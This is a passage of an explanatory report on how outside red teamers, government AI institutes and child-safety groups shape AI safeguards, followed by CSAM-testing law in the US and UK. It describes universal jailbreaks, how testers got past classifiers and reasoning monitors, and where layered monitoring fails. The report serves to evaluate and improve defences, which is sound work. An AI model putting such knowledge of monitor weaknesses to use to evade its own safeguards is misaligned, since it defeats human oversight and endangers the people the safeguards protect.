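Training and testing are harder to keep separate when the same outside company contributes to both. Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks, provided jailbreaks for Beam's training, and Reflection's pre-release evaluations also included Gray Swan tests. Even if the two sets share no prompts, they may be similar in style, in which case good results would be weaker evidence that the model can resist attackers who work differently.

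### What developers have reported

GPT-4 is the earliest well-documented case. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts attack the model, including specialists in cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI says that their recommendations and the training data they provided helped improve the model. In particular, OpenAI collected extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. Its GPT-4 report includes one expert's prompt asking how to make a dangerous chemical with kitchen equipment. An early version of the model gave the steps, but the version released in March 2023 refused.

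This is a clear statement that outsiders influenced training, but a single prompt is not enough to measure the improvement. OpenAI also gave a broader figure, that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but it compares two different models and covers all of the safety work.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published in July 2023, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. The experts learned to jailbreak a secure version of the model that lacked the monitoring on Anthropic's public products. They found that frontier models could sometimes supply detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge. Plushcap's summary of the post lists changes to the training process and classifier-based filters among the measures Anthropic identified for reducing harmful answers.

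Meta used red-teaming sessions to tune Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. More than 350 people took part, including cybersecurity and election-fraud specialists, though the group combined Meta employees with contractors and outside vendors. Meta fine-tuned the model on examples from the sessions, then had people attack the new version. It measured how many prompts per person per hour produced an answer that broke Meta's rules. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. New attacks are a better test than repeating old prompts, but the rate would also fall if the testers were less skilled or more tired.

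For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI increased the number of red teamers from 10 in the first phase to 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. In the third phase, the red teamers tested improved safeguards so that OpenAI could refine them. Their data led to several of the measurements in the system card, and OpenAI used some of their insights to generate synthetic data on particular problems. One measurement covered guesses about a speaker, where the model was supposed to refuse to judge someone's intelligence from their voice but give a cautious answer about their accent. Accuracy rose from 60% in the early version to 84% in the released one, though OpenAI doesn't say how much of that gain came from the red teamers' work.

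GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices is easier to follow from finding to repair. Outside red teamers helped to uncover it, and OpenAI trained the model on example answers spoken in the approved voices. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had planned this training before the red teamers' discovery. It acknowledged that the model could still imitate a user by accident after the training, and it relied on a separate classifier to end the conversation when that happened.

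The developers' 2026 accounts describe training methods in more detail, but they still make it hard to link a particular outsider's finding to a change in the weights. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators tested the refusals of an early snapshot, mainly on catastrophic risks. It also describes supervised fine-tuning on answers that reason about xAI's refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests. xAI doesn't say what the evaluators found or whether their findings changed the training.

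Reflection is more specific about what outsiders contributed. Its reinforcement learning for Beam included jailbreaks written by people at outside vendors and synthetic ones from Gray Swan. However, Reflection describes these attacks as data it obtained for training, not as findings from a review of a nearly finished model.

OpenAI attributes Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques. It cites a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and "remediation" as part of its evidence for the improvement, but doesn't say which outside findings, if any, went into the training. For the preview of its earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI said its staff would reproduce any reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. Mitigation could mean training the model on new examples, but it could also mean retraining a classifier or changing a product setting.

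## When the fix goes into classifiers and product settings

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with UK AISI and CAISI. These accounts are the fullest public record of changes to frontier AI systems prompted by government institutes, and most of the changes were outside the main model. The companies describe retraining classifiers, closing gaps in products and redesigning filters. Neither describes retraining its main model because of something the institutes found.

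### The layers around ChatGPT Agent

Much of the work concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites, runs code and operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, so it had to build stronger safeguards.

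OpenAI first trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give no detailed, practical help on biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Outside the model, a fast classifier checked every conversation for biology. Anything it flagged went to a second model, the reasoning monitor, which checked whether an answer fell into a forbidden category and blocked it if so. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for accounts to ban.

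OpenAI tested these layers separately. On hard prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model answered safely 87.9% of the time without the other layers, compared with 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini. The fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related content. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a test full of difficult cases.

By a rough calculation, the outer layers would block about four in five of the model's unsafe answers. Out of 1,000 hard prompts, the model alone would answer 121 unsafely. The fast classifier would pass about 116 of those answers to the monitor, which would block about 97, leaving 24 to reach the user. This optimistically assumes that the layers fail independently. A prompt that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the monitor, and in the worst case all 121 answers would reach the user. But OpenAI had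 filled the monitor's test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so the monitor may do better on ordinary attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

### UK AISI's work with OpenAI

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field.

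OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the unusually deep access the company gave UK AISI. The institute could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and helpful-only versions of the models. It had the company's internal policy on biological misuse, so it knew what OpenAI prohibited. It could also read the monitors' chains of thought to see why a monitor had let something through. For some tests, OpenAI switched off individual safeguard layers and the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

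A real attacker has none of this access, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder to find from outside. The access helped with repairs because it let testers spend their time looking for weaknesses instead of guessing how the system worked. But it also makes the results a poor guide to how easily a criminal would succeed.

The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again, sometimes on a special configuration that OpenAI had built to follow up an earlier result. The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of fix:

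- engineering changes to the product
- corrections to the way the system enforced OpenAI's policies
- focused training to improve parts of the classifiers

Only the classifier training changed a trained model. OpenAI used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. It did not publish the figures or say whether it held back some of the attacks for the test.

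OpenAI's engineering changes corrected product settings that had let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. UK AISI found these settings when it tested the complete product as well as individual answers. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the material never reached it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent card gives a narrower count for the period before that launch. Testing and patching ran for four rounds, starting on o3 with older safeguards. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, using biological questions supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

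UK AISI's short post *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the outline and refers readers to the companies for details. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so someone trying to develop one on the public product would probably lose their account.

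### Two flaws in a product already on sale

CAISI, the American institute, also worked on ChatGPT Agent, but looked for weaknesses in its computer security. Early access helped its staff learn how the system fitted together. They then attacked the version that OpenAI had already released.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. It reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

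So customers had been using a product with both flaws, which the review did not prevent. But fixing them was much faster than retraining a frontier model would have been.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of this work, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found vulnerabilities before and after launch.

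Anthropic gave the reviewers versions of Claude that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of protection. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they knew whether a failed attempt had come close.

Most of the repairs addressed specific problems. Anthropic patched weaknesses in its early classifiers, improved their detection of disguised requests, and adjusted its filters where the testers had found blind spots. For one universal jailbreak, however, Anthropic decided that a patch would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

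A patch for a single attack has the same limitation as training a model to refuse one exact wording, because the next attacker can change the details. A redesign may stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. But Anthropic published no test results comparing the old design with the new one, so outsiders can't tell how much the redesign helped.

Both companies concluded that ongoing work with the institutes was more useful than a single evaluation before launch. Anthropic's staff and the testers were in daily contact at critical times. The joint government tests of 2024 were much closer to a single evaluation, and they had no known effect on training.

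### What the expert red teamers found

Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also had 16 experienced red teamers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, attack it. They used a pre-release version of the web product, with early versions of the outer safeguards, and tried to get specific information a weapon-maker would need.

The red teamers made 179 submissions. They believed the conversations in 110 were unsafe and those in the other 69 were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 submissions (9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. This percentage is not the model's failure rate, because the red teamers chose which conversations to send in.

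Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of the 16 through moderation or product changes, or decided after a manual review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, or mention retraining the model for any of them. OpenAI still used prompts from this campaign to assess the model's training, in the test on which the model scored 87.9%.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of protection but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat much of the protection at once.

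OpenAI also used the red teamers to test its account bans. It ran two days of their traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. A patient attacker who asked fewer dangerous questions would be a harder test of this process.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, supplied much of the knowledge behind a new AI safeguard in the nuclear field. The agency knows which questions would matter to someone building a weapon, but much of that knowledge is secret. Its staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification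 level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. NNSA couldn't share all its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts generated from examples that NNSA provided. NNSA checked the resulting scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic used NNSA's comments to refine the classifier.

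In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate).

Real traffic is very different from the test, because conversations about nuclear subjects are rare and most are innocent. The absence of false alarms in the test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If about 80 of 300 test prompts were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

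Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running.

NNSA's influence is easier to establish than most reviewers', because Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's list. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained a new model for the task or gave the list to an existing model as instructions. Either way, the classifier didn't change Claude's weights.

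### Why developers choose this route

Changing a filter or product setting is attractive partly because it is fast. Engineers can often do it without retraining the main model and repeating its tests, including after launch.

A classifier's performance is also easier to measure because its task is narrow. Staff can count how many dangerous conversations it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. They can also run an attack with the outer safeguards on and off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI used automated red teaming to find a universal jailbreak for hacking tasks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in a test called CyberGym under this attack, so its own training did little to stop it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after further mitigations it never succeeded. These figures cover only one attack, which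 OpenAI found itself.

Finally, a fix outside the model avoids the side effects of safety training. A developer can also relax a classifier for customers it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers, without retraining the model. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to lift. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved security researchers, partly to make it refuse less.

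The main model may behave as before, but users still encounter the filters. In the difficult test of ChatGPT Agent's reasoning monitor, about 35% of the content it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous cases. A year later, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder some innocent users, and gave people an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model.

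### How long a universal jailbreak takes

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first system's protection against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new method. UK AISI credits such progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including new safety training, monitoring and quicker repairs. The report doesn't name the two systems, so part of the difference may come from comparing different companies.

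Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave further comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from the same month. Each row below compares how long a successful jailbreak took in two cases.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier and a later system, both attacked on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | UK AISI |
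| Other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | Davies |
| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |

A model can therefore seem well protected on the subject its developer worked hardest on, yet be broken within minutes on another. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. UK AISI found, in data from a public attack competition, that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

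The newest figures are for hacking, so they can't be compared directly with the biology results. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the latest ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

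FAR.AI obtained a better result for GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating what a jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for either that model or Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with UK AISI's, because UK AISI's specialists could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels as they worked, and an attacker without that help would probably need much longer.

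In the 2025 tests, red teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, but a LessWrong post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, pointed out that this left it unclear how hard the next one would be to find. UK AISI's repeated rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 partly answer that question for hacking. Even after OpenAI's repairs, testers with inside access could find another universal jailbreak, often within hours.

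### Where the protection ends

A classifier protects only the products and models the developer runs it on. UK AISI found gaps in OpenAI's products, where some material could bypass moderation. Coverage can also differ between models in the same family. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause a harmful answer while the model is writing it. Luna, the cheapest of the three, lacks these classifiers but has the two-stage monitoring that covers the whole family. OpenAI has to train the new classifiers separately for each model because internal activity differs between models.

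Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the outer safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. Safety training also gives limited protection for open-weight models, because users can easily undo it and the developer can't patch downloaded copies. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI sees early evidence that removing harmful material from the pretraining data could help, but it is not yet clear how well that works.

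UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even perfect filters on a closed model might therefore keep a dangerous ability from the public for only a few months. UK AISI argues that such a delay is still valuable because defenders can use it to prepare.

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it greatly strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.6, then did more to build the model's own resistance to jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept the classifiers and account monitoring to deal with attacks that still get past the model.

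## Child-protection groups and the limits on lawful testing

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it had used feedback from child-safety experts at Thorn to update its classifiers and fine-tune its models. This is one of the clearest public claims that an outside group influenced training, because few developers have credited a named group with a change to a model's weights. The claim is hard to check because Anthropic published few details. For models that generate images, the law also forbids the most direct tests.

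### What Thorn's advice changed at Anthropic

Anthropic gave a fuller account eleven months later in *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025). Thorn's experts had advised it on common signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Anthropic used the advice to update its classifiers, amend its usage policy, fine-tune its models and design tests for later ones.

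Outside specialists help because the danger is seldom visible in a single sentence. Someone who asks Claude for help with a friendly message to a 12-year-old may be an aunt or an abuser. Specialists who have studied real cases will notice details that a general safety team might miss, such as pressure to keep the friendship secret. Anthropic's staff can then write example conversations around those details, as they would with any other tester's finding.

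Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report on AI companies, give a third version, based on what Anthropic told them. The three accounts mention different changes:

| Account | Classifiers | Fine-tuning | Usage policy | Tests of later models | Credits Thorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's launch post, June 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's progress document, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
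| Anthropic's entry in Thorn's report, October 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last account may omit fine-tuning simply because the entry is short, and the report links to Anthropic's May document. But Thorn was well placed to confirm that its advice had changed Claude's weights, and did not do so in its report.

None of the accounts identifies the models that Anthropic fine-tuned or describes the training data. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude missed signs of grooming before or after the change. It also mentions no retest by Thorn or anyone else, so the only support for the claim is Anthropic's own statement.

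According to the May 2025 document, Anthropic detected 859 known abuse images in user uploads between April 2024 and March 2025 and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic found the images by matching hashes, so the figure does not measure how Claude responds to a groomer.

Anthropic does most of its testing in this field internally. Its own child-safety experts lead the red teaming, and it commissions additional tests of its policies from outside specialists. The results go to the teams responsible for fine-tuning and safeguards, which consider whether to use them in training, so an outsider's finding may not change the model.

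### The Safety by Design commitments

Anthropic wrote the May 2025 document to report on a promise it had made a year earlier. In April 2024, Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, launched Safety by Design, a set of principles for preventing the sexual abuse of children with generative AI. The principles apply to how companies develop, release and maintain models. Thorn's annual report covers 11 companies that signed up, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

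The principle most relevant to safety training covers feedback loops and stress-testing. Companies promise to test their models throughout development for the ability to produce CSAM and other sexually exploitative material involving children, and to feed the findings back into training. The testing has to stay "within the bounds of law", and the principle doesn't require companies to include outsiders in it.

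Some companies gave much more detailed answers on this principle than others. Google reported that it had developed more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety, covering text, images, video and audio, and that it had evaluated more than 700,000 model responses in its 2024 exercises. It passes the results to its developers as feedback. It didn't say how many of the responses were harmful, so the figures show only how much testing it did.

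Meta was the most direct about changing a model, reporting that it fixes problems partly by fine-tuning. Mistral AI, a French developer, described automated tests of its text and multimodal models and said a fix could involve further training or another layer of protection. OpenAI named post-training, red teaming and separate safety models but gave no figures. Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, had carried out only two trial exercises. Civitai and Invoke said they had no models of their own to test.

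No company reported a failure rate before and after a fix. Thorn collected the answers through a survey and some follow-up interviews, and states that it did not audit them. It offered to compare each company's actions with its promises, but companies could decline. For this principle, the report includes that comparison for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

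Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a blog post on the same first year, was more critical of the industry as a whole. The charity warned that general filters for adult content can miss features specific to CSAM, such as attempts to hide where an image came from. Anthropic had just begun to use such a filter on images gathered from the web, while it worked on adding hash-matching. Advice like this could affect the pretraining data.

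Thorn also called for independent evaluation, because outsiders can find faults that a company's own staff overlook. Thorn has a stake in the industry, since it supplies companies with detection software and consulting. But the obstacle it identified to both internal and external testing is real, because a company may have to break the law to keep the stress-testing promise in full.

### Why the most direct test is illegal

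For most types of harm, a red teamer can keep a successful prompt and the harmful output for the developer to study. If the output is a child sexual abuse image, the tester may have committed one serious crime by producing it and another by keeping it.

AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal in the United States, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Meta told Thorn that federal law forbids even attempting to create it, including for testing or for training a safety system. If Meta is right, a tester could be at legal risk even when the model refuses.

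British law has been similarly strict. Its narrow defences cover bodies such as the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, but not a company checking its own product. UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

The law also slows down fixes to faulty models. NCMEC is the only group that the US government has authorised to handle CSAM, Mithani reports. When one of Thorn's own detection models performs badly, the charity's engineers can't look at the images it got wrong. They have to wait for an authorised partner to review the material and describe the problem. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the charity would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back because it doesn't know which parts are legally risky.

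So the specialists who know most about this kind of abuse may be unable to make the examples that would help a developer most. They can still describe warning signs, as Thorn did for Anthropic. Such advice is easiest to apply to a model that writes text, and Claude produced no images during the period Anthropic's report covers.

### What a lawful substitute can show

Testers work around the ban by checking separately for abilities that are legal to test and that together suggest a risk. Image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on many pictures of horses and astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no such picture was in its training data. Thorn reasons that a model that can depict children and can also depict naked adults should be able to produce sexual images of children.

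If a model has both abilities, the developer has good reason to treat it as dangerous and add safeguards. But the substitute test doesn't measure how well those safeguards work. Suppose two image generators have both abilities, and one blocks 999 out of 1,000 abusive requests while the other blocks 500. The test would give the same result for both, although the second is far more dangerous.

A good result can also be misleading. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had filtered a model's training data to remove about 94% of the material on one concept, such as images of children. In early results, the model could still produce a combined image, in this case a child wearing glasses. If a dataset had ten million pictures of children, a filter that removed 94% would leave 600,000. A developer that has filtered its data and sees the model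 struggle with one of the two abilities still can't be sure that a determined user would fail to combine them.

Developers can also test parts of the product separately, for example by running written requests through the prompt filter with the image generator disconnected. This shows which requests the filter recognises, but not what the generator would produce from the requests it misses, which are the ones offenders will look for.

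Developers face the same problem after a repair. They can compare the old and new versions only on substitute tests, and an improvement there may not carry over to real requests. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which set out the case for changing the law, stated that developers could neither identify when their safeguards failed nor verify that a fix had worked. Missing before-and-after figures for image models therefore can't simply be attributed to secrecy.

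### The proposal for an American safe harbour

Researchers at Stanford University have proposed that Congress create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet set conditions. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow there and co-author of a July 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, told Mithani that red teamers currently work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limits. She wants a short, narrow law that would let technology companies test their models for CSAM.

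There are quicker routes, but they offer weaker protection:

- The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute genuine testers. It did something similar for computer security in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law. A later administration could withdraw the promise.
- The president could issue an executive order, which the next president could revoke. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office.
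- Each company could negotiate its own agreement with the department, though Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

State laws can't solve the problem on their own. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its CSAM possession law, but a tester there could still face federal charges.

One objection is that offenders might pose as safety researchers to escape prosecution. Pfefferkorn would therefore limit immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would make the rule harder to abuse, but it would not protect an academic or a charity that tested a product without the developer's permission, so outside review would still depend on the developer's invitation.

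According to Pfefferkorn, some people in Congress also object to the proposal because they see legal protection for testers as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. She points to the REPORT Act of 2024, which went through the Senate by unanimous consent, as a sign that a narrow child-protection bill can still pass. That law made companies keep the material behind their reports to NCMEC for a year. But testers still had no federal protection when Mithani wrote in September 2025.

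In early 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, including some children, into sexualised images. One can argue from this scandal that developers need to be able to test for the worst outcomes before the public discovers them, and that the law should stop discouraging such tests.

But a safe harbour helps only if the developer chooses to test. Many of the Grok images were of adults, and a company could probably have found that weakness lawfully by testing with photographs of consenting adults. A safe harbour also wouldn't oblige a developer to retrain a model or delay a launch after a bad result. The Grok case therefore supports requiring tests at least as strongly as it supports permitting them.

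### Britain's testing defence

On 12 November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, whose confirmed reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page that may hold many images. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but those in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

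Later that month, the government told the House of Lords that the defence could help a company find its models' weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. To design them out, the company would have to use the test results in training or in its safeguards, which the defence makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

The Bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain crimes. It covers two kinds of testing: investigating whether somebody has made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, and finding out whether a tool could be used for that purpose. Testing an ordinary chatbot or image generator would normally be the second kind.

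The government has said it may authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and it could also authorise its own officials. UK AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, and charge fees to cover the government's costs. UK AISI and the Home Office planned to consult industry, charities, police and academics on how to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

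Those conditions could affect training as well as testing. If an authorised charity may not send a developer the images it produced, the developer's staff will have to work from the prompts and a written description. They might still be able to retrain a prompt filter, but correcting a classifier that inspects finished images would be harder.

The defence can also apply to text. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened an earlier testing power in the Bill to cover other forms of child abuse, such as advice on grooming techniques. The Act's list of offences therefore includes possession of a "paedophile manual", meaning written guidance on abusing children. This could matter for chatbots like Claude, because without the defence, a tester who gets a model to write such guidance may be breaking the law by keeping it.

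The list also includes a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, and doesn't criminalise AI developers whose products offenders misuse. But a careful tester may want to train a copy of a model as an attacker would, to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the tester did this with an image model to study child abuse images, the copy itself could be illegal. The new defence could allow an authorised tester to run that experiment.

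The power to create the defence took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. It protects nobody until both Houses of Parliament have approved draft regulations and ministers have authorised individual testers. The government did not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026. Unless it has, a developer that generates an illegal image in a test is in the same legal position as before the Act.

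Even a working British defence would have limited reach, because most frontier developers are American. An authorised team in London could test a model, but the British rules wouldn't protect colleagues in California from US federal law if they received the resulting images.

### The demand for compulsory testing

Sections 111 and 112 of the Act allow testing but do not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* also noted that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

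Testing should arguably be compulsory because a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already take the problem seriously. But compulsory testing might require many more people to produce and handle illegal material, and the government wants to keep the number of testers low. It could avoid this by making developers submit their models to a small group of authorised bodies instead of running the tests themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation would be an obvious candidate because its analysts already assess abuse images.

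In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked the government whether it would consider legislation to make testing mandatory. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied by pointing to the existing ban on CSAM, the duty on online services to find and remove it, and the new measures in the Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The protocol from Thorn and UK AISI

While the Bill was still before Parliament, Thorn and UK AISI wrote guidance on what companies should do with the results of such tests. Thorn (2025) announced this joint safety protocol on 17 December, saying it extends Safety by Design with new practices. The protocol is for AI model developers and for websites that host models for download.

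The protocol sets out ways for developers to make a model harder to prompt or adapt into producing CSAM. It suggests that hosting sites use monitoring, access limits and procedures for responding to misuse. It also identifies unsolved problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model output. Training and filtering both depend on that detection, so a company could follow the guidance carefully and still miss some of the material.

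Adoption is voluntary. UK AISI has encouraged organisations to use the protocol, but neither it nor Thorn has named a model that a developer trained differently as a result.

UK AISI also warns that testing a model before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially when people can download the weights and run them on their own computers. Offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, so the weights they use differ from any that reviewers tested before release. According to the government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

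## Clinicians and youth advisers as judges of a good answer

Before a developer can train a model to answer well, someone has to decide what a good answer is. Specialists in child protection agree that an image generator should refuse to make abuse images, but it is harder to say what a chatbot should write to someone who has just told it they want to die. A flat refusal can leave that person feeling more alone, and a long, sympathetic reply that never mentions outside help may be no better.

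Clinicians who help decide what counts as a good answer help to write the rules a model should follow or the answers it should imitate, whereas red teamers report when it breaks a rule. Conversations involving psychosis or emotional reliance on a chatbot need the same kind of judgement. If a man believes that aircraft are putting thoughts into his head, agreeing with him could strengthen the belief, but brushing him off could end the conversation before the model suggests seeing a doctor.

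Sensitive conversations are a small share of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The Cyberbullying Research Center puts the number showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 560,000 people a week, and the number showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at more than 1.2 million.

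### OpenAI's October 2025 update

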